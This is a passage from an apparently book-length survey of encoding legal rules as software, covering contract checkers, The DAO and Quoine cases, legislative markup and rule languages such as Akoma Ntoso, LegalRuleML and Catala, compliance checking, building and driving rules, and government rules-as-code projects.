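day 57    Eva's 28 days to fix the problem run out
day 70    all claims under the guarantee expire
day 71    Eva's compensation payment falls due
```

Khoja and colleagues tested ContractCheck on a standard agreement of about 11,300 words in German and English. They adapted the agreement and planted five errors in it. One clause excluded compensation below 20,000 euros, while another capped the total at 18,000 euros, 1% of the 1.8 million price, so the buyer could never receive anything. ContractCheck found all five errors, and each check took at most 30 milliseconds.

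The researchers had planted the errors themselves, and the 30 milliseconds do not include the time they spent translating the contract by hand. They consider a mismatch between a contract and its encoding rather unlikely, because the lawyers on their team reviewed the encodings. Yet the text of their bakery contract sets compensation at 100 euros per 100 missing pretzels, while the encoding sets it at 1,000 euros. If 2,000 pretzels were missing, Eva would owe 2,000 euros under the text and 20,000 under the encoding. The solver can't detect this error, since neither amount contradicts anything else in the contract.

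Researchers have been trying to automate the translation of contracts into formal languages. In one method for Symboleo, a person still encodes a template by hand, and a program then translates the parties' changes if they are written in a restricted form of English. *Towards the LLM-Based Generation of Formal Specifications from Natural-Language Contracts* used GPT-4o and other language models to translate ordinary English contracts into Symboleo. The early results were promising, but the models often broke Symboleo's grammar.

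Newer models should make fewer grammatical errors, and a syntax checker catches those. The checker would not catch a tenfold error in the compensation, so somebody still has to compare the encoding with the text. ISDA is developing AI agents that turn changes in reporting rules into code, according to Mondo Visione's *ISDA Animation* (2026). The agents are also meant to explain when and why somebody made a coding choice, which would help a reviewer.

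### When the code does something unexpected

In spring 2016, investors put about 150 million dollars' worth of the cryptocurrency ether into The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers. The fund's terms gave the code priority over any description of it in words. Simplified, a withdrawal had two steps:

```
1. send the member's share to the member
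2. reduce the member's balance to zero
```

A member's account could itself be a program. In June an attacker used one that responded to each payment by requesting another withdrawal before the fund had updated the attacker's balance. Because the balance still showed the full share, the fund paid again. The attacker drained about 3.6 million ether, almost a third of the fund's total.

A reader of the description would call this theft from a faulty program. But if the code is the whole agreement, it's hard to identify a fault, because the program paid out exactly what its instructions provided. In July, most Ethereum users adopted a change to the ledger that returned the money, while a minority continued with the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic. The terms did not exempt The DAO from US securities law either. The Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that its tokens were securities,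 stressing that this depends on economic realities, whatever technology or terminology the seller uses (SEC, 2017).

The Singapore Court of Appeal had to resolve a similar conflict in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was by far the largest source of standing offers on it. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed its offers, so the program stopped placing new ones. By 19 April very few offers were left. The exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price.

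The seller was B2C2, a trading firm. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that the software could keep running if the exchange showed too few offers. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 received 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms described completed orders as irreversible. B2C2 sued.

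Quoine argued that the customers had mistakenly believed they were buying at close to the market price. A court can set aside a contract if one side knew about the other's mistake about a fundamental term, but nobody at B2C2 knew of these trades when the programs made them. Four of the five judges therefore looked at what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone mistaken would ever accept the offer, and whether he was trying to exploit such a mistake.

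The trial judge had found that Boonen mainly wanted to keep the software running and had twice lowered the fallback price. The majority saw no reason to treat this as exploitation. They also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the trades. Both sides had chosen to let programs trade for them without reserving a chance to review the result, so B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

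Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, thought a court should also consider whether it is unconscionable to insist on keeping the benefit of a mistake after discovering it. The court would then consider the next morning, when people first saw the prices. His approach is easier to extend to programs that learn. The majority's test relies on B2C2's software always giving the same output for the same input, but the programmer of a learning system may have no idea what it will offer.

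Quoine had posted a risk statement on its website a month earlier, warning that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". All five judges held that this statement had never become part of the agreement.

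## Programming languages and markup for legislation, 2004 to 2026

The judges in *Quoine* had to establish which text governed the trades of 19 April 2017. Officials who apply a statute face the same question, because legislatures keep amending statutes. Akoma Ntoso, an open standard for labelling the structure of legal documents, helps them identify the version that applies. It began in 2004 as a United Nations project for African parliaments, and its name means "linked hearts" in the Akan language of West Africa (OASIS, 2019). The standards body OASIS now maintains it.

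### What markup records

Suppose the town raised the garden fee from 100 to 120 euros on 1 January 2026. In simplified Akoma Ntoso, the provision might look like this:

```
<section id="sec_4">
  <num>4</num>
  <p end="amendment_2026">The yearly fee for a garden plot is 100 euros.</p>
  <p start="amendment_2026">The yearly fee for a garden plot is 120 euros.</p>
  <p>A tenant over 65 with an income below 20,000 euros pays 40 euros.</p>
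</section>
```

The labels "start" and "end" point to an entry elsewhere in the file, which gives the date of the amendment and the document that made it. A program can use these labels to assemble the text as it stood on any day, so a clerk who looks up 2025 finds 100 euros. OASIS's *Akoma Ntoso Version 1.0. Part 1* (2018) also separates a law as a lasting thing (the "work") from its wording at a particular time or in a particular language (an "expression"). References between laws usually point to the work, because a law that mentions the garden bylaw normally means the bylaw with all its amendments.

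The nationality program could not record that Parliament passed a rule in 2023 and backdated it to 1983. Akoma Ntoso labels the period in which a provision is valid separately from the period in which it has effect, so an editor could mark the rule as valid from 2023 and in effect from 1983.

But a program can't work out from the file above that it should charge Anna 40 euros. An editor can label "65" as a quantity and "income" as a term, but can't state that the tenant's age must exceed 65 or that the income must stay below 20,000 euros. The designers deliberately left out any model of the legal subject matter because it could have grown to cover almost everything.

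Grant Vergottini, a co-editor of the standard, had AI mark up 33 documents, from the Code of Hammurabi to the GDPR, to show the standard's versatility. His archive includes the King James Bible. The format works for both the Bible and the GDPR because it describes documents, whether or not they contain rules.

Version 2.0 became an OASIS standard in October 2026, according to Vergottini. OASIS's *Public Review Open* (2026) presents the changes as refinements that leave the overall design unchanged. The new version adds labels for annexes and schedules, courts and witnesses, foreign-language passages, and dates in other calendars. Editors can also now label the parts of a definition separately, although the definition itself remains ordinary text. This should help anyone who wants to find and encode the definitions in a statute.

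### What LegalRuleML adds

LegalRuleML is a format for the rules themselves. OASIS's *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* (2021) lets an encoder mark a rule as strict, defeasible or a defeater, as in defeasible logic, and record which rule overrides which. It also provides operators for obligation, permission and prohibition. The encoder can arrange obligations in a sequence, where each applies only after somebody has violated all the earlier ones. For example, a library could encode a duty to return a book on time, followed by a duty to pay a fine.

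LegalRuleML can also record rival interpretations of the same text. In early 2023 an encoder could have stored two versions of the rule on who was "settled" in the UK, one based on the Home Office's old practice and one on the High Court's judgment, each with its source and date. A program would then have applied the version the user selected.

LegalRuleML is not tied to a particular logic. Someone has to translate the file for a solver, and solvers treat conflicts differently. For example, when the arguments about Nora's apples were equally strong, she was refused the licence under defeasible logic, but the matter was left open under Dung's grounded set.

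### Lawsky's argument for default logic

Catala, a programming language for tax and benefit law, requires its users to work in a particular logic. Its designers followed Sarah Lawsky, an American professor of tax law, in choosing it.

Lawsky (2018), in *A Logic for Statutes*, argued that applying a statute is not plain deduction, even after lawyers have settled what every word means. The US tax code lets people deduct interest from their income. It denies the deduction for personal interest, but makes an exception for the interest on many home mortgages. If we know only that Ben paid interest, we conclude that he can deduct it. If we then learn that he borrowed the money for private purposes, we conclude that he can't, but if we also learn that he used it to buy his home, we conclude that he probably can.

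Default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, has rules for this kind of reasoning:

```
a : b / c     given a, conclude c, unless something contradicts b
```

In Ben's case, a is "he paid interest", b is "the interest is not personal" and c is "he can deduct it". A later version, prioritized default logic, ranks these rules to resolve conflicts.

According to inariksit's *Default logic*, a set of notes on Lawsky's argument, Lawsky concedes that lawyers could manage without a special logic. An encoder can get the same answers by writing every exception into the general rule, but default logic lets the encoder keep exceptions separate from the rule, as the statute does.

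A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, objected that nobody can reduce a complex statute like the tax code to rules. The objection does not refute Lawsky's argument, which applies only after somebody has resolved the statute's ambiguities, but it does limit how much of a tax lawyer's work the argument covers.

### Selling a house in Catala

In Catala, the encoder pastes in a paragraph of the law and writes the code directly below it. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, recommend that a programmer and a lawyer do this together. Their main example is section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts some of the profit from selling one's home. A simplified part of the encoding looks like this:

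```
(b)(1)     In general, the exemption is at most $250,000.

           definition cap equals $250,000

(b)(2)(A)  For certain joint returns, the limit is $500,000.

           exception definition cap
             under condition paragraph_A_applies
             consequence equals $500,000
```

When the program needs the cap, it checks every exception:

- If no exception is valid, the base case applies, here 250,000 dollars.
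- If exactly one is valid, its value replaces the base case.
- If two or more are valid, the program stops with an error.

Exceptions can have exceptions of their own, and the same procedure applies at each level.

Paragraph A covers a married couple who file a joint tax return. At least one of them must have owned the home for two of the last five years, and both must have lived there for two of those years. Neither may have used the exemption for another sale in the previous two years. For a profit of 430,000 dollars, and with no earlier sale, the results are:

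| Who sells | Cap | Exempt | Taxable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single owner who has lived there for ten years | 250,000 | 250,000 | 180,000 |
| A couple who have both lived there for ten years | 500,000 | 430,000 | 0 |
| A couple, one of whom moved in a year ago | 250,000 + 0 | 250,000 | 180,000 |

The third couple fail paragraph A, so paragraph B adds up the caps each spouse would have had if unmarried. The Imperial College group had found such hypotheticals tedious to encode. In Catala, the rules for a single seller form a unit called a scope, which the program can run once for each spouse.

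An encoder may not expect the error for two valid exceptions. Paragraph 4 also sets the cap at 500,000 dollars, for a widowed person who sells within two years of the spouse's death, if the couple met the conditions of paragraph A just before the death. Suppose Ruth's husband dies in March and she sells their home in June. US law lets her file a joint return for that year, so paragraphs A and 4 both apply. If the encoder has written both as exceptions to the general cap, the program stops with an error, even though both give 500,000 dollars. The encoder can easily fix this by making one paragraph an exception to the other, but the error appears only when somebody runs a case like Ruth's.

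To encode the section, Merigoux and colleagues also had to state details that its text leaves out. A regulation counts a year as 365 days for this purpose, so "2 years" means 730 days. Someone who moved in on 1 March 2023 reached that total on 28 February 2025, a day before the second anniversary, because 2024 was a leap year. The two years of owning and the two years of living there need not overlap, so a tenant can meet both requirements by renting a house for two years, buying it, moving out and selling it two years later.

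Merigoux and colleagues designed Catala for law that leaves little room for judgement, but section 121 still requires some. The section covers only a "principal residence", and the program takes the dates of principal residence as input. A seller who spends half of each year in Maine and half in Florida must decide which house is the principal one before using the program.

They also used F\*, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a mathematical proof), to prove that the core steps of translating Catala into an ordinary programming language preserve the program's meaning. The proof does not cover whether the person who encoded section 121 understood it correctly.

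### French taxes and benefits

Errors in official calculations have been expensive for France. The pay of its armed forces involves 174 bonuses and supplements. After three attempts to modernize the payroll software, the state had to scrap the new system. Some military families had received 3 cents, and others learned years later that they owed the state enormous sums.

The software that calculated French income tax worked, but hardly anybody could maintain it. It dated from 1990 and had 80,000 lines in a language the tax authority had invented. Programmers had added 6,000 lines of C to get around that language's limits, and these lines directly changed tens of thousands of variables.

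Denis Merigoux and Jonathan Protzenko, two of Catala's designers, worked out with Raphaël Monat how the system behaved and wrote Mlang, a new compiler that translates its code into a form a computer can run. Mlang did away with the C workarounds and matched the results of the authority's confidential test cases. In 2021 the three reported that the authority was moving its production system to Mlang. Another review in Jotwell treats this work as an application of Lawsky's ideas, which seems generous because Mlang runs the authority's existing code, and that code does not follow the text of the tax law as Catala does.

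Catala's designers encoded French family benefits directly from the law and found an error in the official implementation in the process. Their encoding has about 1,500 lines, compared with 365 in OpenFisca, a French system that uses the general-purpose language Python. The comparison is a little unfair to Catala because its file includes the text of the law.

A person born on 29 February 2008 turns 18 on either 28 February or 1 March 2026, depending on whether the date is rounded down or up. Programming languages also handle such cases differently. If a program adds one month to 31 January 2026, Java returns 28 February and PHP returns 3 March, so a claimant's deadline could depend on the contractor's choice of language. Monat, Aymeric Fromherz and Merigoux built a tool for Catala that looks for calculations whose result depends on the rounding. It found several in the encoding of French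 housing benefits, but someone with legal authority still has to decide which way to round.

Proving more general properties of a benefits program is difficult, partly because the rules deal with lists, such as the children in a household. *DueList* (2026) presents a solver for lists and tests it on problems from Catala programs, including a custody score that helps determine who is eligible for family benefits. The researchers picked out these calculations and translated them by hand, so an encoder can't yet run the solver on a whole Catala program.

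### Other ways to write the rule

In OpenFisca, which dates from 2011, the garden fee might look like this:

```
def formula(tenant, period):
    age = tenant("age", period)
    income = tenant("income", period.last_year)
    return where((age > 65) * (income < 20000), 40, 120)
```

The asterisk means "and". OpenFisca calculates the fee for many tenants at once, which helps estimate what a change would cost the town. Any Python programmer can read the formula, but a lawyer may miss the choice in its last line. If the program stores ages in whole years, "age > 65" means 66 or older. The town's lawyer rejected that reading, under which Anna pays 120 euros.

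Logical English, which Robert Kowalski developed with others, is a restricted form of English that runs as a logic program:

```
the fee of a tenant for a year is 120 euros
    if the tenant rents a plot in the year
    and it is not the case that
        the tenant qualifies for the lower fee in the year.
```

"A tenant" introduces a variable and "the tenant" refers back to it. People without technical training can read this, but writing it takes practice because the program accepts only sentence patterns that the encoder has declared. Exceptions rely on negation as failure, as in the nationality program.

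Blawx users fit coloured blocks together in a web browser instead of typing code. Blawx translates the blocks into s(CASP), a relative of Prolog that distinguishes "nobody can show P" from "P is false". An encoder could therefore write the rule on abandoned babies with both its negations, which Prolog did not allow in 1986. Blawx also lets the encoder state that one section overrides another.

Legalese implemented the ACTUS contract types in a language called L4. Legalese's *Default Reasoning and Exceptions* stresses that legal texts keep a general rule and its exceptions in separate clauses. An earlier version of L4 supported this separation with labels such as "subject to" and "despite", which a program converted into formulas for a solver. L4 also has keywords for duties, deadlines and the consequences of a breach. Catala lacks these keywords, so L4 suits contracts better.

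| Language | Easiest to read for | Exceptions | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catala | lawyers with some training | separate, next to their paragraph; two at once cause an error | proof for the core of the compiler; search for ambiguous dates |
| L4 | programmers and trained lawyers | separate clauses | solvers, in the earlier version |
| Blawx | people who don't program | one section can overrule another | a proof for each answer |
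| Logical English | people who don't program | negation as failure | a proof for each answer |
| OpenFisca | Python programmers | ordinary conditions in the formula | test cases |

Many official rules need little of this machinery. The Dutch government's portal for environmental permits uses decision tables, in which each row lists conditions and a result. Graus (2026) examined 95 of the portal's models in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* and found that about 90% of the rules had a single condition. The author of a table chooses what happens when several rows match. The table can, for instance, use the result of the first matching row, or allow several matches as long as they all give the same result. With the second setting, Ruth would get her 500,000 dollars without an error.

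### Why there are so many languages

*Programming Languages and Law* (Grimmelmann, 2022) explains that researchers built their own languages because exceptions are awkward to write in some general-purpose ones. They built these languages for different groups. *About rule languages and interoperability* (Colpaert, 2026) quotes Kowalski and Miguel Calejo as saying that people who work on standards use LegalRuleML, logic programmers use Prolog and s(CASP), and the rules-as-code community uses Blawx. Each language suits its own field, but comparing or reusing rules across fields is very difficult.

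Kowalski and Calejo propose Logical English as a common language. For a conference tutorial in December 2026, they translated example programs from 21 rule systems, including Catala and LegalRuleML, into Logical English or a related language for events. They checked each translation against the original system or an independent reference. A Dutch government team with a tutorial at the same conference showed one article of law in four formats, including the team's own. The team invited users of other formats to explain why it should have chosen theirs.

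Such checks are good evidence that two encodings agree on ordinary cases, but conflicts between exceptions are harder to translate. If two exceptions apply to the same household and nobody has ranked them, Catala stops and defeasible logic yields no conclusion, while a Python program typically returns the result of whichever condition the programmer put first. Whoever translates the Python program has to find out whether the law sets that order or the programmer chose it.

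Colpaert does not advocate any one language and doubts that every administration in Europe will adopt the same one. Colpaert considers the file format easy compared with getting an administration to make somebody responsible for the interpretation its software applies.

### Should code mirror the text?

Catala and LegalRuleML both encourage encoders to follow the structure of the statute, a practice specialists call isomorphism. Monica Palmirani, a co-chair of the LegalRuleML committee, told OASIS that this practice makes rules easier to maintain and trace. According to COHUBICOL, Matthew Waddington likewise wants code that people can trace to the legislation, without added assumptions about how officials will carry it out.

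Code written in Catala can follow the order of the legal text even where one provision depends on a later one, as paragraph A of section 121 depends on paragraph 3, because the compiler works out the order of calculation. A bigger problem is that paragraphs and rules don't match up neatly. The LegalRuleML specification calls for a one-to-one correspondence between units of text and groups of rules, but it also provides many-to-many links, because several provisions may contribute to one rule. For example, an encoder who wanted to mirror the law on who was "settled" would have needed the text of the nationality act, immigration law and European Community law.

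The best-known legal software, such as TurboTax, encodes the tax forms rather than the statute, as Lawsky (2020) points out in *Form as Formalization*. This saves the publisher a lot of work, because the tax authority has already turned the statute into steps that a taxpayer can follow. But the form also contains the authority's interpretation of the statute, and a taxpayer who sees only the form can't tell which parts come from the statute and which from the authority.

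An encoding of the statute has more uses, including automatic explanations and tests of whether the statute is consistent (Lawsky 2024, *Tax Law and Flexible Formalizations*). The US tax code has plenty to test because it contains overlapping provisions and gaps (Marks 2026, *SSRN Review & Roundup*). A form can use a single line for the 500,000-dollar limit under paragraphs A and 4 of section 121, and nobody would notice that both paragraphs apply to Ruth.

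## Automatic compliance checking, from 2006

Automatic compliance checking looks for breaches by comparing a description of conduct with encoded norms. The description may be a planned business process, a log of past actions or the design of a building. While a tax program calculates an amount from one person's facts, a telephone company can use compliance checking to find out whether the way it handles thousands of complaints breaks any rules.

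In 2006 Guido Governatori, Zoran Milosevic and Shazia Sadiq proposed treating compliance as a relation between formal descriptions of a business process and of the rules. Governatori's *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014) presents Regorous, a program that builds on this idea. It is meant to find breaches before a company starts using a process, when they are still cheap to fix.

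### Four steps of a complaint

A process model shows the tasks in a process and the orders in which people may carry them out. An analyst labels each task with its effects, such as "complaint acknowledged". Regorous then simulates every path through the model. After each task it updates the facts, uses a form of defeasible logic to work out which obligations are now in force, and checks whether any has been broken.

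What counts as a breach depends on the type of obligation. The Australian consumer code for telecommunications of 2012 contains all three main types:

- **Punctual:** the company must acknowledge a complaint made by telephone immediately.
- **Achievement:** it must acknowledge an emailed complaint at some point within two working days.
- **Maintenance:** it must not try to collect a disputed amount at any time while it knows that the complaint is unresolved and under investigation.

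Some obligations also persist after a breach. A company that misses the two-day deadline still has to acknowledge the complaint.

Suppose Mia emails her telephone company on a Monday to dispute a charge of 90 dollars. The company has promised its customers a credit of 10 dollars if it acknowledges a complaint late. Its process has four tasks:

| Task | Obligations in force afterwards | Breach found |
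|---|---|---|
| 1. Receive the email (Monday) | acknowledge by Wednesday; don't collect the 90 dollars | none |
| 2. Send the 90 dollars to a debt collector (Tuesday) | the same | collecting a disputed amount |
| 3. Acknowledge the complaint (Thursday) | don't collect the 90 dollars; credit 10 dollars | late acknowledgement |
| 4. Cancel the charge and credit 10 dollars (Friday) | none | none |

Regorous can represent the company's promise as a chain:

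```
acknowledge by Wednesday  ⊗  credit 10 dollars
```

The symbol ⊗ marks a sequence of duties like those in LegalRuleML, in which fulfilling the second makes up for breaking the first. If the late acknowledgement were the only problem, Governatori would call this path weakly compliant. But nothing makes up for sending a disputed charge to a debt collector, so the process fails. The company can fix it by acknowledging complaints on the first day and starting collection only after resolving them.

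A real model would have a separate path for telephone complaints. A process is fully compliant if every path complies with every norm, and partially compliant if at least one path does. Lam, Hashmi and Kumar (2020) argue in *Towards a Formal Framework for Partial Compliance of Business Processes* that a yes-or-no answer doesn't help managers much. They propose numerical scores, which could distinguish an acknowledgement that is an hour late from one that never arrives.

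### Regorous and the telephone company

Governatori's team tested Regorous with a company subject to the Australian code in May and June 2012, a few months before the code took effect. They translated the section on complaints by hand, turning its roughly 100 clauses and the code's about 120 definitions into 176 rules, 33 of which only defined terms. The section contained 90 different achievement obligations but only 5 punctual ones.

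The company had no formal models of its processes, so its own experts drew them with the researchers' help. Regorous found several areas where the existing processes would break the new code. The company already knew about some of these problems, but others were new to its analysts, who accepted them as genuine. The team then corrected the processes and added some that the code required, for a total of six models. The largest had 41 tasks and took about 40 seconds to check on a laptop.

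This is good evidence that the method can find real problems in time to fix them. Governatori doesn't report how many problems it found, how long the translation took, or whether a lawyer reading the same processes would have found them too.

### Too many paths

The largest model had twelve points where the process could branch, eleven with two options and one with three. If all the choices were independent, they would allow 3 × 2¹¹ = 6,144 combinations. Each further two-way choice would double that number.

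Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and van Beest (2021) showed in *Proving Regulatory Compliance* that this growth is hard to avoid, even for processes without loops. If an obligation may contain "and", "or" and "not", as in "acknowledge or resolve the complaint", checking full compliance is coNP-complete, even when there is only one obligation and it always applies. Every known method can therefore take exponential time.

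The proof turns a logic problem into a process. For each statement in a formula, the process has two alternative tasks, one that makes the statement true and one that makes it false. The obligation is to keep the whole formula true. Every path through the process complies only if the formula is true whichever tasks are chosen, and testing that is a well-known hard problem.

Checking is much faster if every obligation, trigger and deadline is a single fact or its negation. According to *Proving Regulatory Compliance*, *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation* (2020) gives a method for this case that runs in polynomial time, even with many conditional obligations. Finding out whether *some* path complies can then be harder than finding out whether *all* of them do. A program can show that all paths comply by checking each obligation separately, but to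 show that some path complies, it has to find one that satisfies all the obligations together.

None of this matters much for a company with 41 tasks, where the check takes 40 seconds, but it would matter to someone who wanted to check a whole hospital at once.

### Patient records and the audit log

A log records what happened, so a program that checks it has only one sequence of events to follow. But logs can omit facts that a legal rule depends on. HIPAA, the American law that protects health information, lets a hospital send a patient's data to the police if it believes the patient's death was suspicious, and no log entry can establish what the hospital believed.

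In *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) let each statement be true, false or unknown. Their algorithm decides the parts of a rule that it can from the log, and returns the rest for a person to check, or for the program to check again when the log contains more.

One of their examples is a rule that the records department must answer a patient's request for her own data as soon as feasible, and within 30 days. Alice asks for her medical record on day 3. The log has another entry on day 7, and on day 11 Bob sends her a message. The program confirms that Bob works in the records department and met the 30-day limit. It leaves three questions for a human auditor:

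- Did Bob's message contain the medical record?
- Was it infeasible to answer on day 3?
- Was it infeasible to answer on day 7?

Garg and colleagues encoded all 84 HIPAA clauses about sending health information. These contain 881 basic conditions, of which 578 need human judgement. Hospitals could reduce that number to 176 with some design work, such as standardizing message formats. The program could then fully check an estimated 17 clauses and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. It could check nothing in six clauses.

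Standard formats still leave some judgement to people. If a nurse labels a message "medications, for treatment", the program can read the label, but the nurse has decided what the message contains and why she is sending it. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that such labels may be wrong. Their estimates count conditions in the law, not how often each one comes up in a hospital. *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011) reports that the algorithm was fast enough for practical use, but the tests used simulated logs.

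### The GDPR in 966 formulas

The most ambitious encoding of a privacy law is probably DAPRECO, which covers the GDPR. Robaldo, Bartolini and Lenzini wrote its rules in a logic related to input/output logic and stored them in LegalRuleML (*The DAPRECO knowledge base*, 2020). The knowledge base has 966 formulas: 271 obligations, 76 permissions and 619 definitional rules. There are so many definitional rules partly because each obligation and permission needs a companion rule that lets other norms refer to it.

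DAPRECO can treat a disputed reading as an assumption that a later rule can override. For example, unauthorized access to personal data counts as a "data breach" by default. If a court decided that access during a security test doesn't count, an encoder could add an exception without rewriting the duty to report breaches.

Robaldo and colleagues left applications of DAPRECO for later work, so its size is little evidence of its usefulness. A smaller project, *Semi-automated checking for regulatory compliance in e-Health* (2021), used Regorous and a set of GDPR rules to check hospital care in patients' homes. In the example, processing a patient's data is permitted because a nurse has collected informed consent. If the law changes, the program can show which processes no longer comply.

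### Does the letter give a valid reason?

Newer systems use language models to translate legal rules into logic. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, check the letters in which California counties explain decisions about food assistance. OpenAI's o1 model translates the regulations and the county's explanation into logic, and a solver looks for contradictions.

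In one case, a county stopped a person's benefits because her income of $2,678 was over the $2,082 limit for a household of one. The solver found no contradiction. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" and left the explanation alone, the solver found a contradiction and identified the income rule. They did this with 50 cases, and the solver gave the expected answer about 98% of the time. It was worse at identifying the right rules, particularly those on income.

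Reversing the outcome produces an obvious contradiction, and real letters go wrong in less obvious ways. Suppose the same person had earned only 1,500 dollars:

```
if income is above 2,082, the applicant is not eligible
income is 1,500
the applicant is not eligible
```

These lines don't contradict each other, because the rule doesn't make everyone below the limit eligible. A solver given only these lines would accept the refusal, even though the county's stated reason doesn't support it. The solver can detect the error only if the encoding also includes the county's claim that the income was above the limit.

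### Building codes since the 1960s

Structural engineers were encoding rules long before business analysts were. Fenves (1966) proposed writing design standards as decision tables, like those the Dutch permit portal uses now. In *Adapting the AISC Specification to Computer-Aided Design*, Goel, Fenves and Gaylord (1971) applied the idea to the American specification for steel buildings. They wanted a format that made revisions easy, because engineering knowledge was changing fast.

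The rule on how much compression a steel member may carry shows how this works. Simplified, it has two conditions, so the table needs four columns:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slenderness is below a set limit | yes | no | yes | no |
| The member is a long brace or other secondary part | no | no | yes | yes |
| Permitted stress | formula A | formula B | A, adjusted | B, adjusted |

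An engineer can see at a glance that the table covers every combination. In ordinary text, a missing case is much easier to overlook.

The idea never caught on the way Fenves had hoped. In *Information Technologies in Construction* (1996), he compared it with STRESS, a program he had helped write in the 1960s to calculate the forces in a structure. STRESS spread quickly among engineers, but the work on standards had no comparable impact. A later expert system for designing to a standard influenced researchers but wasn't robust enough for practical use.

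Today an architect's software usually holds a digital model of the building. *Automated Facility Enumeration for Building Compliance Checking* (2025) describes several systems that combine these building models with language models. Madireddy and colleagues' system turns building codes into scripts that check the design. In Ying and Sacks's system, a language model plans the checks, retrieves the data and runs the checks.

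Cities have also started to use AI for permits. Seattle DJC's *Can AI be used to speed the permitting process?* (2026) reports that one tool was 87% accurate at finding incomplete applications and 92% accurate at assessing whether designs complied. Everett, in Washington State, is expanding a pilot meant to reduce delays for new housing, according to Seattle DJC's *Everett expands AI tech test to speed housing permits* (2026). The German state of Thuringia has a building-permit pilot too. The 92% figure is hard to judge without knowing what the errors were, because a missed problem with a fire exit may end up in the finished building, while a false alarm takes a reviewer only a few minutes.

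### How far is a safe distance?

An automated car has to check its own driving many times a second. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to keep enough distance to avoid a collision if the vehicle in front suddenly slows down or stops, but it doesn't specify a distance.

In 2020 Sebastian Maierhofer, Matthias Althoff and colleagues in Munich encoded motorway rules in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "at some time in the past" to ordinary logic. Simplified, their rule on distance is:

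```
always:
    if a vehicle is ahead in the same lane
    and it did not cut in during the last 3 seconds
    then the gap is at least the safe distance
```

The three seconds give the car time to fall back when somebody squeezes in front of it. The safe distance comes from physics. If both vehicles travel at speed v, it is

```
v × reaction time  +  v² / (2 × own braking)  −  v² / (2 × front vehicle's braking)
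```

The formula turns the vague word into a number, but only after somebody has chosen a reaction time and two braking rates. At 100 km/h the choice makes a large difference:

| Reaction time | Own braking | Front vehicle's braking | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 14 m |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 30 m |
| 1 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 44 m |

German drivers learn to keep a following distance in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, which is 50 metres at 100 km/h. The schedule of fines sets graduated penalties for distances below 25 metres. A car with fast reactions and good brakes could satisfy the formula at 14 metres, but its owner could still be fined.

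Engineers choose the values in research, but governments have begun to set them for cars on sale. A 2020 UN regulation on automated lane keeping required a minimum gap of 1.6 seconds, or about 27 metres, at 60 km/h. Such a number is easy to encode and test, and the officials who set it can be asked to defend it.

### Is it worth the upkeep?

The measured benefits are mostly speed and accuracy in tests. The Regorous study comes closest to showing a practical gain, but it doesn't put a value on the breaches it found. None of these studies measures the cost of keeping an encoding current, although the technology's builders have long stressed that encodings are easy to revise.

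Keeping a compliance checker up to date must take considerable work. In 2018 the Australian regulator issued a separate standard on handling telephone complaints, so a company still using the 176 rules would have had to review them. American model building codes appear in a new edition every three years, and cities add their own changes. A company also has to update its process models whenever staff change how they work, or the program will keep approving a process that staff no longer follow.

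Language models reduce the work of writing a first draft. In *Legal Requirements Translation from Law*, Singhal and Breaux (2025) used a language model to convert American state laws on data breaches into Python code that labels each rule, condition and exception. The code passed 89.4% of the tests, which, at 21 tests per provision, leaves about two failures in each for somebody to find and correct.

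As with the British pension program, the cost of encoding rules is easiest to justify when one encoding serves many cases, such as the designs submitted to a permit office. The telephone company had only six processes to check, so it would probably do better to share the cost with its competitors, since the same regulatory code binds them all.

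## Governments publishing rules as code, 2011 to 2026

The regulator could publish one encoding of the rules for all telephone companies, instead of leaving them to share one among themselves. Governments call this practice rules as code.

COHUBICOL notes that "rules as code" has no settled meaning, and people use it for three aims. The town with the garden plots could encode its fee rule after the council has adopted it, when the doubt about "over 65" is already part of the law. It could have a programmer work with the drafters, who might then notice the doubt and write "after the 65th birthday" before the council votes. Or it could give the code legal force, so that a court would have to consider the program when deciding what Anna owes. Most government programmes encode existing law. A few have drafted text and code together but left the text as the only binding version.

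### Encoding law that already exists

French economists at a government think tank started OpenFisca in 2011 to estimate the effects of tax and benefit reforms. A public website, Mes Aides, later used it to tell people which benefits they could probably claim, and the National Assembly used it to estimate how an amendment to income tax would affect typical households. The benefits offices kept their own software and still decided claims, so a prediction from the website gave a claimant no right to the money.

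The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) encoded part of federal income tax law for Direct File, a free website for filing tax returns. The rules formed a "fact graph", in which each fact is either entered by the taxpayer or calculated by the program from other facts. The program can therefore work out which facts are still missing. About 140,000 people in 12 states filed with Direct File in 2024, and nearly 300,000 in 25 states did so in 2025. The IRS published the source code in 2025, but in November of that year it told the states that it would not offer Direct File in 2026. The Trump administration argued that private companies could do the job better.

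Anyone can still copy the published rules, but they are going out of date. The standard deduction for a single person was $14,600 for 2024, and Congress raised it to $15,750 for 2025. Anyone who reuses the code has to find and make every such change without help from the IRS.

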